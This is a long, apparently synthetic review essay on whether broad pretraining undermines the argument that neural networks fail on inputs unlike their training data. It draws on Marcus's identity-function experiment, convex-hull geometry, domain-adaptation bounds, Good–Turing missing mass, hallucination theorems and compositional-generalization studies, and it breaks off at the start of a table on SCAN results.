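# Does broad pretraining weaken the argument that AI cannot handle situations it has never seen?

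## The argument that AI fails on situations it has never seen

Out-of-distribution generalization is a machine-learning system's ability to respond correctly to inputs unlike its training examples. Critics of neural networks have argued since the 1980s that these systems mostly lack this ability and will therefore fail in new situations. When critics first made this argument, a network usually learned one narrow task from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The language models of the 2020s learn from a large part of what people have written, so a criticism of narrow systems may not apply to them.

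### Training, pretraining and generalization

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training means giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the right one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights contain everything the network has learned.

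Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very broad collection of text, images or other data. A language model learns to guess the next word. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how guessing can amount to a skill, using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first sixteen symbols give the starting board (fifteen tiles and a blank), each later symbol names the next tile to move, and a full stop marks the solved puzzle. A model that guesses the next symbol correctly is choosing the next move. The puzzle has about ten trillion solvable starting boards, so no training set will hold them all, and a model that solves boards it never trained on is generalizing.

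A model's training distribution is the range of inputs in its training, together with how often each kind occurred. An input is out of distribution if it is very rare in that distribution or falls outside it. The same input can be ordinary in one respect and new in another. For example, a sentence may contain only common words but be longer than any in the training text. Calling an input out of distribution is therefore not very informative without saying what is new about it.

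### The premises

With these terms the argument fits in three lines.

1. The reliability premise: learned behaviour is reliable only on inputs near the training data.
2. The novelty premise: the world keeps producing situations far from the training data.
3. The conclusion: a trained system will fail in those situations.

Strictly, the premises support a slightly weaker conclusion, that nobody can rely on the system in new situations, though it may still get some of them right. How much this conclusion matters depends on how often such situations arise and how serious a failure would be, so it matters more for a car than for a writing aid. The argument also depends heavily on what "near" means, and its history consists partly of attempts to define the word.

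### Systematic thought

The reliability premise grew out of a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s a school of psychologists, the connectionists, proposed neural networks as models of thinking. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On the older, "classical" view, this is because the mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and can combine the same symbols in different arrangements. A network that only links whole inputs to whole outputs could learn one sentence without learning the other.

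Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might implement a classical system of symbols. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this left for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they fail as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing symbols, they are no alternative to the classical theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement.

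Half of the dilemma is irrelevant to whether AI can handle novelty. If a network handles new sentences, an engineer does not mind if it uses something like symbols internally. The part of the 1988 argument that still applies is a testable demand: a system that has mastered the parts should also master their rearrangements.

### A network that could not copy odd numbers

Ten years later, Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, tested the complaint with an experiment in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained a network to learn about the simplest rule there is, the identity function f(x) = x, whose output is the same as its input. The inputs were ten-digit binary numbers, and the network had ten input units and ten output units, one for each digit, with ten "hidden" units between them. After training on all 1,024 possible inputs, it copied every one.

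Marcus then trained the network on even numbers only. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so none of the training examples had a 1 in the last place. The network failed to copy odd numbers when tested on them. For example, it answered 1111111111 (1,023 in decimal) with 1111111110 (1,022). Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus also informally asked adults about a five-digit version of the problem, and they consistently copied the final 1.

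The cause lies in the training rule, known as back-propagation. After each example, the weight on the connection from a unit *a* to an output unit *j* changes by

learning rate × error signal of *j* × activation of *a*,

where the error signal of *j* is (target − output) × output × (1 − output).

The last input unit has activation 0 for every even number, so the product is also 0 and training never changes the weights leading out of that unit. They keep their initial random values. The last output unit has a target of 0 in every example, so its error signal is always negative and training pushes its output toward 0 whatever the other digits are. The formula for its weights contains no term for any other output unit. The network is therefore in effect ten separate learners, and what the other nine learn about copying does not affect the last one.

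Marcus noted that the network's answer was not wrong in any absolute sense, because the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" fits all the training examples as well as identity does. The network had learned a rule that people would not have chosen.

The paper also defines "near" exactly. It treats each input as a list of features, each with two possible values. An input lies inside the *training space* if every feature value in it occurred somewhere in training, even if that combination never did. It lies outside if any feature value is new. For example, 111 is inside the training space of a network trained on 101 and 011. Marcus claimed that networks of this type can often generalize inside the space but never properly outside it. So in 1998 he did not think it was impossible for them to handle new combinations of familiar values.

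Marcus thought that more experience would not have helped. With more examples of the same kind, a network that had learned to complete "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. He also tested examples of a different kind, in what looks in hindsight like a small pretraining study. He first trained the network to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included. He then trained it to write the digits in reverse order, using only even numbers. It did not reverse odd numbers correctly, so its experience with the last digit in the copying task had not helped it in the reversing task. By contrast, people who are told that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H will immediately say that S O C becomes C O S, and they can do the same with squiggles that are not letters.

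These results are sound for the networks they concern. Marcus's proof covers models in which each weight learns independently of the rest, and he noted that it does not apply to some networks with explicit machinery for variables. Current language models have a different design, which applies the same weights at every position in a text and lets the model copy a word from earlier in it, so they can easily complete the "an X is an X" sentence with an invented word. His letter puzzle can now be given to a model as an ordinary prompt. The more general worry remains that many rules fit any set of examples, and that a network may learn one that differs from the human rule on cases outside those examples.

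"Near" is harder to define exactly for a large model, because nobody can list the feature values in its training text the way one can list ten binary digits. In the LessWrong thread *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a participant asked what is left outside the training distribution once "inside the training distribution" covers everything ever written and every abstract recombination of it. One can always explain a failure afterwards by saying that the input must have been too far away, but then the reliability premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test the premise, someone has to say what is new about an input before the model answers.

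### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A high score can also mislead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills, a distinction that much later testing relies on. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks, relative to its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how hard the generalization is. If two systems play a game equally well, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice to get there. Chollet argues that a system with unlimited priors or experience can show high skill at any number of tasks while having almost no ability to generalize.

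An extreme case is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, so the test measures memory. But even an uncontaminated test can overstate the ability of a model trained on thousands of similar problems. This is why Chollet later built the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles are meant to be new to everyone.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that Chollet's definition captures the whole intuitive notion. In practice, a system with vast experience and modest learning ability may rarely fail, because its users rarely ask for anything new. Chollet's measure bears on the reliability premise, but it does not show how often that premise matters in use.

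### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus has made the same argument since 1998, though its targets have changed. He states the novelty premise most bluntly in *Breaking news*, an essay on scaling: "There will never be enough data; there will always be outliers." In the same essay, he concedes that current models are not lookup tables and do generalize to some degree. In June 2025, in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, he called this reasoning the "training distribution argument" and dated it to his 1998 paper.

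Marcus's writing in 2026 is more mixed. In the spring, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he repeated that language models have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalization. He cited an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one peg to another. A hybrid of neural network and symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of three-block trials, against 34% for the best robot-control model without a planner. On a four-block version new to all the systems, the hybrid succeeded on 78% of trials and the models without a planner never finished. The hybrid was built for the task, as Marcus acknowledged, so the comparison favours it. Around the same time, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he credited the success of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to the conventional rule-based code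 around the model rather than to scale.

Then in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models available at the time. It did very well on the newest ARC-AGI test, and the organization behind the test reported that the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games for its own use. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and the symbols "extraordinarily vindicating". He said the key question was how robust the capability is, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world. A month later OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus wrote that the new system behind them might be a real step toward general intelligence or might not generalize beyond mathematics at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

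In his 1998 paper, Marcus argued that a system needs built-in machinery for handling symbols, because the usual kind of learning could not produce it. If Astra's symbols come from hand-written components, he was right that the machinery is needed and that it must be built in. If they come from training, he was right that it is needed but wrong that it must be built in. Marcus himself says that little is known about how the system works. Either way, his present claim is narrower than the old one, since it concerns whether an ability that plainly exists will hold up, and in which fields.

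### Two ways in which breadth could weaken the argument

Broad pretraining could weaken the novelty premise by leaving fewer situations new. The networks in Marcus's paper learned tiny domains, such as 100 facts about two families or a balance beam with 625 possible arrangements. Suppose, for comparison, that each document independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular situation. The chance that a collection of N documents does not contain it is (1 − 0.000001)^N, which is about 37% for a million documents and about 1 in 22,000 for ten million.

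However large N grows, some situations will be too rare to appear in the training data, so Marcus's sentence about outliers stays true, but people will run into outliers less often. The calculation also overstates the benefit of breadth, because one example may not be enough to learn from and no quantity of old documents covers what happens after training ends. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further with their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need continual updating.

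Breadth could also weaken the reliability premise by giving a model skills that it can reuse in situations very different from those in which it learned them. Compositional generalization means handling a new combination of parts that were each learned in other combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded this ability, and later tests such as SCAN measure it with invented commands. A model may also perform a task zero-shot, without training or worked examples for that task, or use in-context learning, picking up a task from material in the prompt with no change to its weights. A model that takes the two letter reversals from its prompt and applies them to S O C has done what Marcus's network could not do after pretraining on a related task.

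If broad pretraining helps only by covering more cases, performance should fall as cases get rarer and collapse on newly invented ones. A model that has learned reusable skills should still perform well on invented cases, provided it knows their parts.

### Coverage gaps and reasoning gaps

Failures divide along the same line, into coverage gaps and reasoning gaps. In a coverage gap, the model fails because a needed fact, skill or concept was missing or too rare in training. For example, an assistant asked which bus goes to the hospital names a route that the city dropped last week. In a reasoning gap, the model fails even though it demonstrably has every piece it needs. For instance, an assistant correctly reports that the film ends at 22:50 and the last bus leaves at 22:40, then recommends taking that bus home after the film.

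More data, or a look at the current timetable, corrects the hospital answer. It is much less clear that either would correct the other answer. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) found that even reasoning models' results fluctuated strongly when simple problems were changed in ways that kept their structure and difficulty the same. Missing knowledge is not an obvious explanation when a model solves one version of a problem but fails another.

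It can be hard to tell whether a real failure is a coverage gap or a reasoning gap, because the answer depends on what the system can do in other situations. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus discusses a crash in which a car's software encountered an overturned double trailer. The computer scientist Phil Koopman explained that the system had not been trained on pictures of such a thing, while a person would have seen that something big was in the road. On that account, the crash reflects a coverage gap. It would count as a reasoning gap if the same software had reliably recognized large obstacles in odd positions and braked for them elsewhere.

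### Kinds of novelty

"A situation it has never seen" covers at least seven things, and a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

| What is new | What stays familiar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The type of problem and its rules | An unseen scramble of the 15 puzzle |
| The combination | Every part | A noun met only as a subject, now used as an object |
| The length or depth | Each single step | A Tower of Hanoi with more disks |
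| One rule of a well-known problem | The wording and the setting | A river-crossing puzzle in which everyone fits in the boat |
| The rules themselves, which the player must discover by acting | General skills such as exploring and counting | A game without instructions |
| A fact or concept | The language of the question | A bus route that changed after training |
| The physical surroundings | The task | A trailer on its side across a motorway |

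The rows in the table are less separate than they look. A person would see an odd number as just another example, but the way Marcus's network encoded numbers gave odd ones a feature that was absent from its training data.

People fail on some of these as well. Nobody can state a fact they have never come across, and few can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads although they know every step, which is a human example of a reasoning gap. People do well on others. Marcus cites experiments by DeLosh and colleagues in which people extended linear, exponential and quadratic functions beyond the range they had practised, which a network model could not do adequately. A model's failure should therefore be compared with human results on the same items under similar conditions. These conditions include whether the person has pencil and paper, and what harness the model has, meaning the software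 that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use.

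## What theory says about unseen inputs

Several mathematical results define "near the training data" exactly. Some show how much data a trained system would need to succeed on new inputs in a particular way, but none shows that such a system must fail on them.

### New inputs and the convex hull

The most literal definition of extrapolation comes from geometry. A picture with 100 pixels is a list of 100 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull of its training points, and extrapolates when the point falls outside. Researchers often assumed that networks do well when they interpolate and worse when they extrapolate.

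Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in more than about 100 dimensions interpolation almost never happens. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi. Suppose someone picks N training points and one new point independently and uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies inside the hull goes to 0 if N is below

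2^(d/2) / d

and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100 the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points, and for d = 200 it is about 6 × 10^27. The theorem describes a limit, so these numbers only indicate a rough size. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had given a year earlier, is that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume close to the surface. A new point therefore nearly always sticks out past the old ones in some direction.

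Photographs do not fill a ball evenly and may occupy a thin region, but Balestriero and his co-authors found that thinness does not make interpolation easy if the region is curved. In their simulations, even for points along a single winding curve, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the whole curve. They also tested real photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A network trained on ImageNet turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and the researchers kept a few of these at random. About 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs when they kept 10 numbers per photograph, but only about 1% did when they kept 30.

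If extrapolation means handling inputs outside the convex hull of the training data, networks routinely extrapolate successfully when they classify photographs. Being outside the hull therefore cannot explain why a network fails on an input, because the photographs it classifies correctly are outside the hull too.

The hull is also the wrong boundary for Marcus's copying network. Each ten-digit binary number is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others, so any number left out of training was outside the hull, whether even or odd. Marcus's "training space" is a more useful boundary because it includes the left-out even numbers and excludes every odd one.

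Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) challenges this result in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, where the network has already transformed its input, most test samples fell inside the hull of the training samples. The two studies disagree about how often networks interpolate in their internal representations, but they agree that hull membership is a poor guide to performance. Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training data track accuracy better. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, lie outside the hull but not very far from it.

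So a weaker version of the reliability premise still holds. Distance from the training data may well matter, but it has to be measured in a space where similar inputs are close together, and a network's training partly determines that space.

### A guarantee for changed conditions

Learning theory has its own way to compare old and new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users (the "source") and then given to a new user (the "target"). They prove that, with high probability, every filter the learner could have chosen satisfies

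target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + sampling term + λ.

The source error is the share of the existing users' mail that the filter misfiles. Half the divergence is the largest difference, across all pairs of filters the learner could have chosen, between how often the two disagree on the existing users' mail and how often they disagree on the new user's mail. If two filters agree on all the old mail but disagree on 40% of the new mail, half the divergence is at least 40 percentage points. The learner cannot use the old mail to choose between those two filters.

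The sampling term covers the error from estimating the divergence with a limited number of messages. It grows as the set of filters becomes more flexible and shrinks as the sample grows. Finally, λ is the lowest total error, on old mail plus new mail, that any single filter in the set can achieve. If the new user has a different idea of spam, λ is large and no filter in the set works well on both old and new mail.

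The proof compares the filter in use, h, with the best joint filter, h\*. On the new mail, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new mail exceeds their rate on the old mail by at most half the divergence. On the old mail, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new mail is therefore at most its error on the old mail, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of h\*'s errors on the old and new mail.

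Two possible rules for the last digit in Marcus's network are "copy it" and "always write 0". They agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one, so half the divergence is 1, the largest value it can have. The source error is 0 for both rules, and λ is 0 because copying is right everywhere. Leaving out the sampling term, the theorem guarantees an error on odd numbers of at most 100%. Both rules satisfy this bound, although copying makes no errors on odd numbers and always writing 0 is wrong on all of them. A large value on the right-hand side therefore means there is no guarantee, but it does not predict failure.

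For neural networks there is usually no guarantee. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which the user lacks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 bounds of this family in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They then calculated four of the bounds for networks that classified handwritten digits and X-rays under changed conditions. All four were above 1, which made them uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. Some became informative only after the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them, and even then the method required the old and new data to overlap.

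Broad pretraining can reduce the divergence by adding more kinds of mail to the source. It may also help in a way the formula doesn't capture. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the divergence depends on the set of classifiers under consideration and is determined by the worst pair in that set. Suppose pretraining gives a model a strong tendency to copy digits rather than write a constant. The set still contains both rules, so the bound stays at 100% while the actual error falls to 0. Only experiments can show whether pretraining creates such tendencies.

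### Estimating how much is still unseen

We can quantify the novelty premise with the *missing mass* of a data set, which is the probability that the next observation will be something the data set does not contain. The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of things that occur exactly once by the number of observations. If 20,000 things occur exactly once in a million observations, about 2% of future observations should be new.

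An observation picked at random from the million would have been new to someone who had seen only the others exactly when it was the only one of its kind, which happens 2% of the time. The next observation is in nearly the same position relative to the full million, so its chance of being new is also about 2%. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs that the error of this estimate is of the order of 1/√n for n observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the underlying distribution. For a million observations, that is about a tenth of a percentage point.

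The missing mass, which is the probability that the next item is new, depends on whether the items are words or sentences. In a large collection of English text, words that occur only once make up little of the text, but most long sentences occur only once. The missing mass is therefore small for words and close to 100% for long sentences. More data does not always exhaust the supply of new items. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant share of the distinct items occurs only once, however large the collection grows.

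The estimate also requires new observations to come from the same source as the old ones, so it fails when that source changes. A collection of a city's old bus timetables might mention every route hundreds of times. No route appears only once, so the estimate of the missing mass is zero. If the city then renumbers all its routes, every route in the next timetable will be new. The old counts contain no information about this change because they reflect only the process that produced the old timetables.

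### Facts seen once, false statements and discoveries

An unseen fact is not yet an error, since a model might decline to answer or guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala connect the two for *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. They consider a model that is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Under their assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%,

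hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small terms.

One small term shrinks as the training set grows. The other is small when possible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.

If half the facts of some kind are still unseen, a calibrated model has to give roughly half its probability to statements outside its training data. It cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about who ate what, where and why. If half of such posts occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model will make up about half of the posts it writes.

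The setting is idealized. The model writes without a prompt, the training data contain no errors, each document holds at most one fact, and the world does not change. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for *arbitrary* facts, such as what someone had for lunch, but not for *systematic* facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts. They also acknowledge that later training can reduce hallucinations while making the model less calibrated, and that a model can consult a database of facts. Their theorem therefore applies to facts missing from the training data, and errors about systematic facts must have another cause.

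Later work by Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keeps the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true but drops the requirement of calibration. It shows that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, and that more data does not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing such statements. In this framework, then, saying something new nearly always means saying something false. The bound is also not a precise formula for real models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients to its terms and found that they varied considerably with the model and the data.

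If every unseen statement is as good as any other, no learner can discover anything. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, published in November, therefore change that assumption. They add a *frontier* of candidate statements that the training data make plausible without settling, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Everything else unseen remains hopeless guesswork. A discovery is a true statement from the frontier, and the same share of once-seen facts now limits discoveries from both sides. Leaving out miscalibration and small terms,

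α × (1 − ρ) × once-seen share ≤ expected discovery rate ≤ β × once-seen share,

where ρ is the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. With a once-seen share of 2%, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 0.1% and 1% of the model's output would be discoveries. They come at a price, because the model cannot separate true candidates from false ones within the frontier. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will produce one falsehood for every discovery.

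Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea on two open-weight language models that had already undergone general pretraining. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and an outline of a crystal with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of test formulas that one model found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. In the DNA task, the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types, and success again rose with the share of sequences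 seen only once.

As a control, the researchers held the number of distinct element combinations fixed. A higher once-seen share still led to more discoveries, so variety alone was not the cause. In a second control, they trained on the same examples three or five times. Calibration got worse at high once-seen shares and the trend disappeared, as the theory would suggest.

The experiment supports a practical lesson about training data better than it supports the theorem. The once-seen share covered only the additional training, not the vast pretraining before it. The researchers also set that share themselves, whereas Good–Turing estimation uses the share found in a natural sample. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem did not strictly apply to the main test, because the later database version had a different mix of elements from the earlier one. On those later materials, 98–99%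 of the models' output was new at every setting, and the gain came from true formulas replacing false ones. Still, a model that gives the right formula for a material first recorded after its training has done something that a strict reading of the reliability premise rules out.

### Counting combinations of skills

A frontier of plausible candidates presupposes that the model can put known things together. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer an argument that large language models must do this, and its core is simple counting. From 1,000 skills one can choose five in

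(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120

ways, which is about 8.25 trillion. Suppose the training text consists of 100 billion passages and each one calls for exactly five skills. The passages can then cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. A model that handles even 10% of them must have handled many that it never saw, and for a model that handles most of them, nearly all were new.

The argument depends on how many skills there are. A passage that calls for ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 100 billion such passages could in principle cover all 8.25 trillion sets of five from 1,000 skills three times over, and the argument would fail. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 800,000 trillion sets of five, the same passages cover at most 0.003% of them, and the argument holds. Arora and Goyal have numbers of this kind in mind, since they speak of tens of thousands of elementary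 skills and allow the list to be almost as long as the training text.

Counting alone does not show whether a model handles most combinations. The rest of the theory addresses this using *scaling laws*, formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. Part of that error is unavoidable, because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. The rest, called excess error, falls by roughly half each time the model and its data grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that excess error reflects misunderstanding. For example, a model that cannot tell who "they" refers to in a sentence about councilmen and demonstrators will predict the following words badly.

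They then link each passage to the skills needed to understand it, and assume that each passage draws its skills at random. As the excess error falls, the model misunderstands fewer passages. Because the links are random, when the set of misunderstood passages is small, few skills, and few combinations of skills, can have most of their passages in it. Competence on combinations therefore improves almost as fast as competence on single skills.

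This argument concerns average performance and doesn't explain what happens inside the model. It takes the scaling laws as given and considers only text from the same distribution as the training data, so only the combinations of skills are new. It also makes the strong assumption that skills are drawn at random. Real writers combine legal terms with careful definitions much more often than with rhyme, so a model could do well on the average passage but fail on unusual pairings. The Skill-Mix test was built to examine whether models succeed when the pairings are chosen at random.

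### How far pattern matching can reach

Arora and Goyal do not explain how a model might get from old combinations to new ones. One candidate is pattern matching, which critics often mention without defining. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025, earlier titled *The Coverage Principle*) defines it precisely enough to calculate its limits.

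Suppose one text mentions that Anna's mother was born in Lyon, and another that Ben's aunt was born there. This is weak evidence that they are the same woman. If the texts also give them the same employer, street and first language, the evidence is much stronger. A reader who then learns where Anna's mother went to school can infer where Ben's aunt did, although no text mentions it. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they have led to the same result in at least k shared contexts and never to different results. The *coverage* of a training set is everything that can be reached from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments any number of times. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization by such swaps, so it cannot go beyond coverage. A computer can work out this boundary from the training data before a model is tested.

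To isolate this kind of learning, they trained small language models from scratch on invented puzzles. In the basic puzzle, one table maps two input symbols to a hidden middle symbol, and a second table maps that symbol and a third input symbol to the answer. They gave the model only the three input symbols and the answer. They filled both tables at random, so there was no rule to find beyond the two-step structure.

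With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test combination of known table entries, if one shared context counts as sufficient evidence. The model needed around 20,000 examples to get them all right, and it learned combinations with more shared contexts sooner. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models have trouble with rare combinations in ordinary text, where an input can be covered but have too little support for a model to handle it reliably.

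They also prove how the need for data grows. For a puzzle with n symbols, the number of examples needed for perfect pattern matching grows roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is thus 2 if one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as the learner needs more of them. In experiments it was 2.26, so ten times as many symbols require about 180 times as many examples. For a three-step puzzle the exponent was 2.58, which requires about 380 times as many. Making the model twenty times larger left the exponents almost unchanged. Training it to write down the middle symbols, a form of *chain of thought*, reduced the three-step exponent to 1.76, which requires only about 58 times as many examples.

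One variant of the puzzle remained hard despite all of this. It uses the second symbol twice, once to find the middle symbol and again in the second table. Two pairs with the same middle symbol then behave alike only if they also share their second symbol, so the evidence that they belong together is divided among many small groups. Models still made errors after training on most of the possible combinations, and writing down the middle symbol helped only partly. Chang and colleagues think planning problems may be hard for language models for a similar reason, since earlier choices often affect the outcome through several routes.

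Accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. The puzzle's design made this inevitable, because no learner can work out an entry in a random table without having seen it, so the result does not strongly support the reliability premise.

Real subjects are seldom random tables, so a learner may be able to generalize in two further ways that Chang and colleagues describe but deliberately exclude from their puzzles. It can use a general property of an operation, such as getting 7 + 5 from 5 + 7 by knowing that order does not matter in addition. It can also reuse one operation in several places, such as looking up a person's mother and then that mother's mother to find a grandmother. Neither method is confined to coverage. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which studies new tasks, points out that Chang and colleagues'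 theory covers only new inputs to one fixed task. Chang and colleagues therefore establish that if a system learns only by swapping fragments, it needs a rapidly growing amount of data and never gets past a known boundary. Their models had no pretraining, so the experiments cannot show whether broad pretraining would have supplied the other two mechanisms.

### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, November 2026) is the most sweeping recent statement of the reliability premise, and it drops such conditions. It claims that language models cannot produce valid scientific data beyond their training distribution, and that larger models, more data or better prompts will not change this. It places a task beyond a model's "Novelty Horizon" if the task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the learned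 correlations do not contain, or concerns information from after training ended.

Kimuya and colleagues present this limit as formal, but their argument assumes it. Their definition of the horizon treats "lies beyond the horizon" and "the model cannot reliably perform the task" as equivalent. Their justification for the first condition begins "Because M is a statistical interpolator", where M is the model, but whether a model can do more than interpolate is the point in dispute. They describe at length how language models predict the next word, but they give no theorem that derives the limit from that description.

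The first condition also conflicts with the geometry above. If Balestriero and colleagues are right, ordinary test photographs lie outside the hull, yet networks classify them well. Kimuya and colleagues allow the hull to be drawn in some "appropriate" space of internal representations. That might avoid the problem, but whether an input falls inside the hull would then depend on the space chosen. The third condition is more plausible, since a model's weights cannot contain a measurement that nobody had made when it was trained. But some later facts can be inferred from earlier ones, as the materials experiment suggests, and a harness can let the model look up others.

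Their evidence comes from a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model, older than the GPT-6 Astra that Marcus discussed, to write a program that simulates measurements of the circuit, and compared the results with real measurements. Given only the basic voltages and currents, the model produced data that obeyed Ohm's law almost perfectly, with deviations of about 5 × 10^-17 ohms, compared with about 6 × 10^-3 ohms in the laboratory. The simulation left out the separate noise in real instruments' voltage and current measurements. Given the full experimental procedure, the model still produced voltages entirely in the wrong range. The data were also poor when they asked the model for numbers directly.

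The model clearly did this job badly, but the reason is much less clear. A program that calculates voltage from current will satisfy Ohm's law exactly, whoever writes it, so the missing noise may reflect a crude simulation rather than a barrier in the model. The failure with full instructions is harder to dismiss and might be a reasoning gap. But one circuit cannot show that a boundary exists, let alone that it lies at the hull. To show that, someone would have to determine whether many tasks fall inside or outside the hull, independently of the model's answers, and then compare its success on each side. Kimuya and colleagues rely on a verbal argument to place their circuit outside the hull.

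They also specify what would count against them, but the standard is very hard to meet. Anyone who claims that a future model has crossed the horizon must show that its design has changed fundamentally, because better scores may come from tasks that "still lie inside" the hull. By that rule, even the new mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 could be reclassified as interpolation. Chang and colleagues' claim is easier to refute, because anyone can compute their boundary from the training data and check whether a model gets past it.

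## Experiments on combining known parts

Nobody can list everything in a commercial language model's training data, but researchers who write their own training set know exactly what it contains. They can directly test what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded by training a network on the parts, withholding certain combinations, and then asking for them.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, invented a small command language, SCAN, for this purpose. It has 13 words and six actions, and each of its 20,910 possible commands has one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means turn left twice to face backwards, jump, then walk three times.

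Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to read a command word by word and then write the actions one by one. They tried 180 network designs on several ways of dividing the commands into training and test sets.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|
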